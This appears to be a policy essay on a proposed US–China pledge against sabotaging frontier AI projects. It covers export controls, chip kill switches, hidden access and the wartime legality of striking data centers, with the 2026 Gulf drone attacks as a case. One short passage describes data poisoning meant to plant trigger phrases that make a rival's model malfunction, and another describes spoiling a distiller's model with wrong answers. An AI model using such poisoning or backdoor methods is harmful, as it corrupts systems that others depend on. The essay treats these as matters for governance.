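It is less clear whether Chinese companies ever had a right to the rented chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing capacity did not fall under its export regulations. The bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. The law firm also says it is uncertain whether Congress has given the bureau the authority to issue all of the new rule.

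Repairs raise a similar problem. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes a bill that, in an earlier version, would have barred companies such as ASML, a Dutch firm whose machines print circuits on silicon, from servicing some equipment that customers already had. The version that congressional leaders cleared in December 2026 would let them do so with US permission. Refusing to repair a machine is withholding, even if the machine breaks down a year later, whereas sending it a remote command to stop would be sabotage.

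### Copying and hiring

Stealing model weights is espionage because the owner's copy still works, even though the theft may hurt a developer more than a week without power would. It would become sabotage if the thief also deleted or changed the original. The United States and China addressed some commercial theft in a separate 2015 commitment.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In a technique called distillation, the rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In 2026 the White House science office accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Distillation may break the developer's terms of use, but it leaves the model unchanged. Sending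 questions in order to overload the service would be sabotage.

Hiring a rival's engineers is ordinary competition, no matter how much it sets back the rival's project, but paying an engineer to corrupt the code before leaving is sabotage. Killing or kidnapping scientists also goes beyond ordinary competition. Because staff are part of a frontier AI project, the pledge should cover them explicitly.

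### Hidden access

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state, which Beijing denies. In February 2024, US agencies and several allied governments warned that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, partly because the targets were of little use for ordinary spying.

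Hidden access to a rival's systems damages nothing until someone uses it to attack, so it is not sabotage under a test based on damage. But a pledge that allowed such access would let each state prepare an attack it had promised never to carry out. Banning all hidden access would go too far, because intruders who can read a training cluster's files can often delete them too, so the ban would also rule out most digital spying.

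The pledge could instead forbid hidden access to systems that are far more useful for sabotage than for spying, such as the controls for a data center's power and cooling. The distinction is imperfect, since a spy might read the power controls to estimate how many chips are running. Still, a victim that discovered the access could cite a violation before any damage occurred.

### Chips that report their location or switch off

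Exported chips could give the seller's government hidden access. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chips it sold in China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator cited claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's chips had "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied, in a statement carried by Fortune (2025), that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Customers would find this hard to check, because a modern chip has billions of components and runs software they may not be able to read.

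The regulator also pointed to calls in Congress for tracking. The Chip Security Act, as published by the House China Select Committee, would have required exporters to fit advanced chips with location checks within 180 days of becoming law. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted other methods as well, such as on-site audits. One option in that draft was for the chip to answer a signal from a trusted server. The reply time shows how far away the chip can be:

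maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip that responds within a hundredth of a second is at most 1,000 kilometers away. This timing check does not reveal which building the chip is in, and it cannot by itself turn the chip off.

Nvidia's industry association publicly called the requirement potentially infeasible, but Nvidia staff said privately that they could meet it, according to a congressman quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reported that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense legislation, but it was not yet law. That week Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can report the chips'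 location for US government audits.

Off switches are more dangerous. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the Chip Security Act, pointed out that the bill would have had officials assess whether chips also needed a kill switch or a way to reduce their performance. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill must not be read as requiring them, so a company could still add one, and a later Congress could order it to.

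Under the test, a location check is allowed because it gathers information. Using an off switch on a chip in a Chinese data center would be sabotage, even if the manufacturer had built the switch in before the sale. A secret off switch that nobody has used resembles Volt Typhoon's access, and the pledge should forbid it for the same reason. If the seller discloses the switch and the customer accepts it, the switch is closer to a condition of sale, although a cautious government would not want its AI industry to run on such chips.

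China has reason to worry about tampering during shipping as well. A January 2026 US rule allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China if an independent laboratory in the United States first tested the chips. The stated purpose in the Federal Register is to verify their performance, but Fudan University's analysis reports that the arrangement increased Chinese fears of backdoors. Joint inspection, or testing by a laboratory that both governments trusted, might reduce this suspicion.

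### Poisoned text and cut cables

The test does not clearly cover data poisoning, because someone who posts poisoned text on their own website has not touched anything that belongs to the rival. The pledge should therefore also cover material that a state plants so that a rival's model will train on it and malfunction.

When a state publishes text that ends up in a rival's training data, whether that counts as sabotage depends largely on intent. Propaganda may make a chatbot friendlier to one government, but it was written for people. A page designed to make a model fail whenever a certain phrase appears has little other use. A state that tried this would also endanger its own developers, who collect text from the same internet.

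A company that suspects a customer of distilling its model might give that customer wrong answers, which would spoil the model the customer trains on them. This is better seen as defense than as sabotage, because the customer can avoid the harm by not copying.

Cutting a data center's power line is sabotage even if the chips are unharmed, because it disables the data center. A saboteur could claim the target was something else on the same line, so the pledge should apply whenever the state knew that a protected project would lose power. Refusing to sell fuel to the power station is withholding, not sabotage. Sabotage of undersea cables is harder to identify because fishing gear and anchors regularly break them by accident. A training run inside one building could continue after a cable broke, but users overseas might lose access to the finished model.

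### What peacetime law already forbids

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. A peacetime missile strike on a foreign data center would violate it unless the attacker was acting in self-defense or had Security Council authorization. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if using force would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. An open threat to bomb a rival's data centers, as at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, is therefore legally doubtful even if nobody carries it out.

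Whether digital sabotage counts as force is less clear. Many governments would treat a cyberattack as force if its effects resembled those of a physical attack, as they would if it wrecked cooling equipment and burned out the chips. Corrupting a training run destroys no equipment, and most governments have not said whether they would call it force. France has said it does not rule out treating cyberattacks without physical effects as force.

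A separate rule forbids intervention, and the same court held in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, that a state may not use coercion in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system. Secretly spoiling a company's model might not qualify as intervention, because the saboteur makes no demand and the decision to build the model may have been the company's, not the government's. Some lawyers argue that taking away a state's choice is also coercion. The judgment supports treating export controls differently from sabotage. The court did not regard the US trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention, although it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries.

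Governments also disagree about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that a cyber operation can break international law just by violating another state's sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule against this in cyberspace, and a Pentagon lawyer said in 2020 that his department's view was similar in some ways. China insists on sovereignty in cyberspace. It could therefore consider secretly corrupting a Chinese AI training run illegal, while the United States considered it permissible. A pledge not to sabotage each other's AI projects would settle that point between them without resolving the wider dispute.

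Under international law, a state that has suffered an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations to the offender to make the offender stop. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. They would not justify sabotage to prevent superintelligence, because no treaty forbids building it, so a rival that builds it has not yet done anything unlawful.

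Self-defense is no easier to claim. The Charter allows it "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments also accept it when an attack is imminent. The traditional standard, from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time for deliberation. A model that might give a rival decisive power in two years would not meet that standard. When Israel bombed Osirak to prevent a future Iraqi bomb, the UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with the United States voting in favor. The argument would be stronger if a state had solid evidence that its rival was about to use a finished AI in a disarming attack, and weaker if the danger was loss of control, because the rival would not be planning an attack.

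A government that fears a rival's AI project might do better to plead necessity. Necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from "grave and imminent peril" and did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant danger may count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Experts disagree too much about superintelligence for anyone to show today that its dangers meet that test. Necessity also can't excuse aggression, so it might excuse corrupting a training run but not launching an air raid.

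### The UN norms of 2015

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime conduct in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support digital activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public.

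Each government decides which infrastructure it considers critical. Britain added data centers to its list in 2024. The longstanding US list of critical sectors includes information technology and energy, so a data center that runs systems for hospitals or banks has a strong claim to protection, as does the power grid that supplies it. A site that only trains models has a weaker claim because it doesn't yet serve the public. A government could strengthen that claim by declaring its frontier data centers critical.

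That would help less than it seems, because the norm covers only acts "contrary to its obligations under international law". A state that thinks the law permits it to corrupt a foreign training run can also think it is respecting the norm. The norm also doesn't apply to missiles. Under another of the 11 norms, states should try to prevent "harmful hidden functions" in technology products. This bears directly on secret off switches in chips, but it is also voluntary.

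### Why silence on export controls may look one-sided

Washington presents its chip controls as defensive. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the November rule closes a way around existing restrictions. The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that rivals could use advanced AI to develop weapons or conduct cyberattacks. It also says openly that it is intended to "undermine" the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

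Chinese officials describe the same rule as an attempt to hold their country back. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry's objection to "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of US law to companies in other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carries a statement in which the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened "countermeasures", apparently meaning retaliation in general rather than countermeasures in the legal sense. Neither ministry called the rule sabotage, so Beijing may already accept some version of the distinction between export controls and sabotage.

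China may still dislike a pledge that does not count export controls as sabotage. The United States could keep using them, its main method of slowing Chinese AI. Both countries would give up hacking, but the United States needs it less, while it is one of China's few ways of slowing American AI. China can restrict exports too. The Straits Times reported that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Refusing to sell these minerals would not count as sabotage either, but a shortage of them affects AI developers less directly than a shortage of advanced accelerators.

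Including limits on chip export controls would make the pledge fairer to China, but it would turn the talks into a trade negotiation that would probably take years. It would be simpler for the pledge to state that it neither restricts export controls nor accepts them as legitimate, so that China could sign without endorsing them.

### Draft wording

A pledge along these lines might read:

> Neither party will intentionally damage, alter the working of, or disable the data centers, chips, software, model weights or training data of the other's frontier AI projects, wherever they are, or harm their staff. Neither will knowingly cut off the power, cooling or communications on which these projects depend, or plant material meant to make their models malfunction. Neither will install hidden means of disabling the projects, or keep hidden access to their power or cooling controls. Neither will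 direct, pay or knowingly help others to do these things. This pledge does not cover hiring staff, gathering information in ways that leave the other's systems working as before, or refusing to sell, rent or repair. Excluding these acts does not mean that either party accepts them as lawful or friendly.

The draft does not say who owns a training run on rented machines, so an American order to a Malaysian data center could still cause a dispute if it took effect mid-run. The draft also does not settle what happens to smuggled chips. Washington might feel free to disable chips that it never allowed China to buy, but Beijing would see machines in its own data centers stop working.

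The clause on hidden access forbids only the clearest cases. A spy inside a training cluster could keep the ability to wreck it and truthfully say he had only collected information. Because the draft uses the word "intentionally", a saboteur could claim that the damage was accidental. The parties would need some way to ask about a suspicious failure before assuming it was sabotage. The draft also does not specify whether the promise still applies once war breaks out, when different law applies.

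## When is an AI data center a lawful target in war?

Countries at war may lawfully destroy some of each other's property, which can include data centers. This was largely theoretical until March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Both data centers belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to customers over the internet. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the strikes the first documented case of armed forces deliberately attacking commercial data centers.

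### The attacks in the Gulf

AWS at first said that "objects" had struck a UAE site and started a fire, in a statement quoted by 404 Media. A day later, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), the company said that drones had "directly struck" two UAE sites and that another had hit close to a site in Bahrain.

AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones disabled two of the three UAE zones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists disruptions at three large UAE banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem.

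Some of the damage was permanent. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. In September AWS said it could not restore that region or one of the UAE zones (Reuters, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Customers lost whatever data they had stored only there, but most had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

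A few drones did damage that one of the world's richest companies could not repair in six months, although the continuing war probably slowed the work. An AI developer with copies of its model weights elsewhere could also move, but it would have more trouble than a bank finding enough spare chips.

It is less certain that Iran aimed at the Bahrain site on March 1. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack was deliberate (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). AWS confirmed only a strike nearby, which could have been a near miss or an attack on something else.

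Fars said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, said that AWS hosted US military computing in Bahrain. AWS declined to comment. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defense institute RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these sites. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life there.

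Later reports vary in reliability. On April 1, Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had set fire to a company's facility but did not name the company, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. A source told the Financial Times that the facility was Amazon's. The next day, the Guards claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026). In July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Nobody had confirmed this when Thubron's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* reported it, and the outage was not evidence of a strike because the region was already offline.

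Iran also threatened many sites that it is not known to have hit. On March 31 the Guards named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Boeing and JP Morgan, and said they would attack a facility "for every assassination in Iran" (IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*). Days later Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI. The UAE has since considered dispersing its main AI project and putting parts of it underground. On November 30, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported a new threat from Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's security council, to attack US-linked data centers if American strikes resumed.

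### The strikes in Tehran

Iran's data centers came under attack too. On March 11 a missile destroyed a digital security center of Bank Sepah, a large state-owned bank, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). NDTV describes the missile as "apparently" American or Israeli. Iran's foreign minister said the building was a bank branch full of employees, The Jerusalem Post reported. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that the United States and Israel attacked at least two Tehran data centers on March 5, so accounts differ on the timing, the number of sites or both.

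A US-Israeli strike hit a data center at Sharif University of Technology on April 5, according to the news agency Fars. News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) relays the agency's claim that the data center supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. If the account is right, this is the closest any state has come to bombing another's AI project, although there is no sign that the platform was near the frontier. By early August the two sides had struck at least five data centers between them, according to a CNN count relayed by Phoenix TV.

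### The two-part test

The law of armed conflict divides all objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. The usual definition is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
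2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

China has joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the definition also binds them as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as binding. The same rules apply to both sides, whichever started the war.

Whether a data center is a lawful target usually depends on its "use", meaning what it does now, or its "purpose", meaning what its owner intends it to do later. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a Just Security article by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, explains that the particular building must serve the military or be almost certain to do so in the future, so a contract between Amazon and an army is not enough.

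They consider the first condition fairly easy to meet. A data center that processes intelligence or runs military AI meets it, but one that only stores park rangers' personnel files does not. The second condition depends more on the situation. The attacker's advantage must be concrete rather than speculative, but it need not be immediate. Backups elsewhere do not legally protect a site, but they reduce the advantage of destroying it.

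An attacker who doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026), an analysis for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, emphasizes that armed forces must do everything feasible to check a target before attacking. Iran's stated reason for the Bahrain strike therefore counts against Iran, because a state may not bomb a building to find out what it does. Checking a data center is hard because cloud companies keep their customers secret and can move work between sites in moments, so a correct finding may soon be out of date.

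Moffet and Travers think the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt, more cautiously, say the attacks were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that outsiders can't tell whether they had one. Their conclusion is the safer one on whether the buildings were lawful targets. But an attacker who did not know what a building was for, and made little effort to find out, may have broken the law even if it turns out to have hosted military computing.

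### Buildings with two kinds of customer

A dual-use facility serves civilians and armed forces at once. On the prevailing view, the whole building becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would offer a definite military advantage, even if most of its customers are civilians. Lawyers disagree about what duties an attacker then has toward those civilians.

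The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that an attacker can't hit separately. If a bank and an army kept servers in the same building, these countries would leave out the damage to the bank's servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thinks the attacker must count that damage.

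Both sides count dead technicians, damage to neighboring buildings, and foreseeable injuries and deaths elsewhere, as when a hospital loses its patient records and doctors give the wrong drugs. Mere inconvenience, such as being unable to order food, does not count. It is unsettled whether a loss of service counts when it causes no physical harm.

Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that bombing a dual-use data center may be indiscriminate because a bomb can't pick out the military servers. They build on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. As they read it, a cyberattack on a whole data center is unlawful if a narrower one could have disabled only the military servers. They conclude that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers. Their argument works only if each server is a separate object. If the object is the building, as most lawyers think,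 bombing it isn't indiscriminate for this reason, though it may still be unlawful because of the harm it does to civilians.

Attackers must also take precautions, including choosing the method that would harm civilians less when two would work equally well. If hacking can cut off an army's access to a data center, the attacker may have to use it instead of missiles. A wartime pledge that banned only hacking would therefore rule out the less harmful method while still allowing bombing.

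A warning is another precaution, and the Guards told employees of the 18 companies to leave their workplaces. Such a warning may save lives, but it doesn't make a civilian building a lawful target.

### Are model weights an object?

The rules above protect civilian objects, and lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an object. The Tallinn Manual reports that most of its experts thought it did not, because nobody can see or touch data. Others, including the ICRC, worry that this view leaves essential civilian records unprotected.

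Model weights are data. If data counts as an object, the weights of a purely civilian model have the same protection as a civilian building. If it does not, an enemy that erased them without damaging any equipment might not have attacked an object, though the owner could lose years of work. The draft pledge at the end of the previous section names model weights, so it would settle this point for the states that made it, if it still applied in war.

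### Industries that pay for the war

The Pentagon's manual on the law of war interprets "military action" broadly, so an object can contribute to it by helping the enemy sustain a war, even if soldiers never use the object. The standard example is cotton, which the Confederacy exported to pay for arms during the American Civil War. Most other governments and many scholars think this goes too far, since almost every successful business pays taxes that could help fund a war. The International Law Association, a body of legal scholars, requires a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting, whereas the Pentagon says the contribution need not be direct or proximate.

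Bank Sepah was processing salaries for military personnel when the missile hit, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the United States had earlier sanctioned the bank for financing Iran's defense ministry. These military ties could make its data center a lawful target on the broad view, but on the narrow view paying soldiers is too remote from the fighting.

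An enemy could also use the broad view against the United States. Rezaei told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy" was within Iran's reach and that American families would lose wealth. Economic pain is not a military advantage under either view. But an enemy could use the Pentagon's reasoning to argue that AI companies now earn so much that they help pay for American wars.

### Four facilities

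A cloud site that hosts military work is a lawful target if that work matters to the war. Microsoft reserves data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and in northern Virginia for the Defense Department, and Ioannis Kalpouzos of Harvard Law School told The Intercept that an enemy could lawfully attack sites used in this way. The Gulf sites are much harder to judge. The Pentagon normally requires its contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases. But an army may want to run AI close to the battlefield to avoid delays in sending data. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore think any military use of the Gulf sites more likely involved running AI than storing files.

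A site that trains a commercial model is harder still to justify as a target, even if the armed forces also license the model. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up the bombing of Iran, and Anthropic had built Claude partly with half a million chips in an Amazon data center in Indiana. Having trained Claude in the past does not make that site a lawful target, but Kalpouzos thinks it could become one if it is currently training the model the military uses, for instance to recognize objects better.

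Suppose instead that the site is training the next general-purpose model, which both soldiers and civilians will use. A tank factory is a lawful target before any tank leaves it, because armies are its only likely customers. A factory that makes ordinary trucks is a less obvious target, even if an army buys some. The AI site seems closer to the truck factory unless the armed forces have already arranged to use the new model. Even then, the attacker would need to show a definite military advantage, which is difficult if the model won't be ready until after the war. A signed military contract and a release date next month would make the attacker's case much stronger.

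A state laboratory that trains a military model is the clearest target of the four, because its purpose is military from the beginning. Its civilian engineers, however, keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the hostilities, and UNIDIR treats it as an open question whether running a dual-use data center could ever count as direct participation. Developing a model for later use looks more like working in an arms factory, which on the usual view does not make a civilian a target. An attacker must therefore include the engineers in its estimate of civilian deaths. A university like Sharif, which runs a national AI platform, isn't a military laboratory just because the state supports it.

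The fourth facility is purely civilian, and attacking it is unlawful, however valuable it is. The "purpose" condition covers intended future use, but it requires more than a possibility that a civilian AI project will one day produce a decisive weapon. A state that feared its enemy's progress towards superintelligence would need evidence that the project was meant for the armed forces. The sabotage that MAIM envisages therefore does not become lawful just because a war has started for some other reason. In practice, though, a government would probably find it easy to believe that a wartime enemy's very capable AI was for military use.

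### Countries outside the war

States often run their computing in other countries, so an attacker may want to bomb a data center in a country that is not fighting. Under the law of neutrality, warring states must leave neutral territory alone, and neutral states must not help either side fight. As an exception, a 1907 convention allows a neutral state to let both sides keep using its telegraph and telephone lines. This exception was meant for messages passing through. A data center that analyzes drone footage for an army does much more than that, and governments have not agreed on whether the exception covers it.

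Some governments claim that if a neutral state will not stop one side in a war from using its territory to fight, the other side may act there itself. UNIDIR warns that a state might feel compelled to attack computing far from the battlefield, which would spread the war. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the United States might want to shut down a Chinese military AI model running in an American-owned data center in Malaysia. It could first ask the Malaysian government to switch off the machines, or order the owner to do so.

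The UAE and Bahrain were not typical neutral states, because both hosted American forces. Klonowska and Schmitt think this might have raised questions about attacks on the bases. But Iran also hit targets with no known military use, which in their view started an armed conflict with both countries. The targeting rules therefore applied to the data centers. The UN Charter determines whether Iran had any right to attack those countries.

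Owners of data centers struck in war can expect little compensation. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, points to the Spanish-American War of 1898, when the US Navy cut telegraph cables belonging to a British company. A tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed the company nothing. The company's agreement with Spain had required it to carry official messages, much as cloud companies now carry government data.

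### Separating military from civilian computing

States must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from enemy attacks. Moffet and Travers compare a data center to a munitions factory, which a state should not put in a residential area. They want armed forces to use data centers that are physically separate from civilian ones. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, also calls for strict separation of military and civilian computing, so that data centers do not become lawful targets.

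Klonowska and Schmitt also describe less demanding options. An army could use self-contained modular data centers, which Amazon already makes for the Pentagon, or share buildings only with customers whose loss would do little harm, not with banks or hospitals. Where full separation is impossible, Buzatu proposes strict compartments inside shared systems. These software barriers may help against hackers but would not stop a fire.

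She also wants governments, companies and civil society to work out how existing law applies to military AI on private clouds. Her model is the Montreux Document of 2008, which did this for private military companies without creating new law.

Separating military and civilian computing has drawbacks. Armies rent commercial computers because these are often better than the ones they own, and moving into their own buildings would show an enemy where to aim. Governments sometimes make the mixing worse. Abuwasel notes that many governments require public data to stay inside the country, which pushes government and business customers into the same few buildings.

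Military and civilian AI are easier to separate in use than in training. A developer can copy finished weights to a military data center and run them there, so that soldiers' requests never reach the machines that serve civilians. But if both groups use the same model, its training run cannot be divided into military and civilian parts. Physical separation would therefore protect ordinary cloud sites better than frontier training sites.

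### Should the pledge apply in wartime?

Existing law forbids attacks on purely civilian data centers, so a wartime pledge of restraint would matter most for sites that an enemy may lawfully attack or whose status is disputed. States are free to accept more restraint than the law requires, and two nuclear powers have reason to. In a war over Taiwan, even a lawful strike on data centers deep inside China or the United States might look like the start of a much larger attack.

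If the pledge had no exceptions, each army could direct the war from a protected site. But if any site that supported military operations lost its protection, the pledge would mostly repeat existing law, and states would have the same arguments over which sites qualify.

A narrower promise might help. The two states could name their main training sites in advance, keep military operations out of them, and agree not to attack them even if the armed forces later license the resulting models. Data centers where the armed forces ran those models could still be attacked. This would reduce doubt about what each building is for and set aside the argument that AI companies are lawful targets because they help pay for the war.

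The weakness is that each side would let its enemy train better military models. Because a training run takes weeks or months, this would hardly matter in a war of a few weeks but could matter a great deal in a long one, so the promise might have to expire after a set period. Each side would also need some assurance that the other was not secretly running its war from a protected site, and the secrecy of cloud computing makes that hard to provide.

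A pledge limited to peacetime has to specify when peacetime ends. If any exchange of fire ended the pledge, a skirmish between two warships could expose every data center in both countries to attack. The pledge could instead remain in force until one government gave the other formal notice of war. A state planning a surprise attack might give notice only an hour beforehand, so the pledge should stay binding for a longer period after notice.

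In wartime, compliance would depend mainly on fear of retaliation. The Gulf war is a discouraging example. After the Bank Sepah strike, Iran's military command said the attack had given it a "free hand" against economic targets in the region, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards later described their July attack on Amazon as a response to an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. They chose data centers as punishment, although whether a building is a lawful target depends on what it does. But Iran had few valuable data centers to lose. The United States and China both have many, so each would have more reason to spare the other's.

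## What do attacks on digital infrastructure in the Russia–Ukraine war show?

Six months after the drone strikes in the Gulf, Amazon still had not been able to restore some of its data centers. Russia's war against Ukraine offers more evidence about recovery from hacking. Since 2022, Russian hackers have knocked out several large networks that Ukraine relied on, and the owners have usually reported when service returned. Those dates give a rough idea of how long an AI developer might need to rebuild after a similar attack.

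### The Viasat satellite network

On February 24, 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides internet access in Ukraine and much of Europe. According to the *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the network's American owner, Viasat, the hackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device. They then reached the system used to manage customers' modems and sent the modems genuine management commands that overwrote part of their memory. Tens of thousands of modems went offline, many within 45 minutes.

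The satellite was unharmed, and Viasat fully stabilized the network within several days. A factory reset could revive the modems, but sending customers new ones was often quicker. Five weeks after the attack, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

The attack on Viasat cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It also disrupted the remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, according to the encyclopedia article *Viasat hack*. The European Union, the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia on May 10, about eleven weeks after the attack.

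It is harder to say how much the attack helped the Russian army. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. But Viasat says the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly.

### Wipers and a missile

Russian hackers also used wipers, malicious programs that erase a computer's data. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that they launched one against 19 Ukrainian government bodies and infrastructure operators the day before the invasion. Over the next four months, they tried eight destructive programs on 48 agencies and companies. Early in the war, Russia also aimed a cruise missile attack at a government data center.

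Microsoft says defenders stopped the hackers far more often than they failed. In March, for example, its software automatically detected and blocked a wiper aimed at a shipping company in Lviv. But Microsoft sells cloud services and security software, and its report recommends both. In another report, Microsoft acknowledged it could not evaluate the broader strategic effect of Russia's digital operations.

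Several times, Russia used hackers and conventional weapons against the same target. In Dnipro, it attacked a government agency's computers on the same day its forces attacked government buildings.

### Moving the state's data abroad

A week before the invasion, the Ukrainian government ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, where a missile could destroy them. A law that took effect on December 15, 2021 had also made it harder to move data abroad by banning the processing of protected personal data in clouds or data centers outside the country. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie (2021) thought the ban was probably meant to cover only public registers, but its wording was much broader.

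On February 17, 2022, Ukraine's parliament passed a law on cloud services. Microsoft says this allowed the government to "evacuate" its data, but the law did not take effect until September 16, according to a 2024 analysis by Ukraine's digital ministry. In the meantime, an emergency cabinet resolution of March 12 let national and local authorities put their systems in foreign clouds, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. Officials could also keep backups of registers on drives in Ukrainian embassies.

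Parliament then passed its own wartime law, which Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022) announced on March 18. The law ruled out data centers in Russia, in occupied territory, or under Ukrainian sanctions, according to BRDO, a Ukrainian policy institute that helped draft it.

Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials on the day of the invasion, and its suitcase-sized storage devices were in Kyiv on the third day of the war (Panfilovych, in *Amazon helped Ukraine bring 10 million gigabytes of data from government agencies*). There may have been no clear legal basis for moving official data out of Ukraine before March 12. By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had moved more than 10 million gigabytes of data from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and other organizations, according to its *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present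 and build its future*.

Microsoft says its effort reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and enterprises. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said 16 of 17 ministries moved "within days". The two counts do not match, and both companies had an interest in making the rescue sound impressive.

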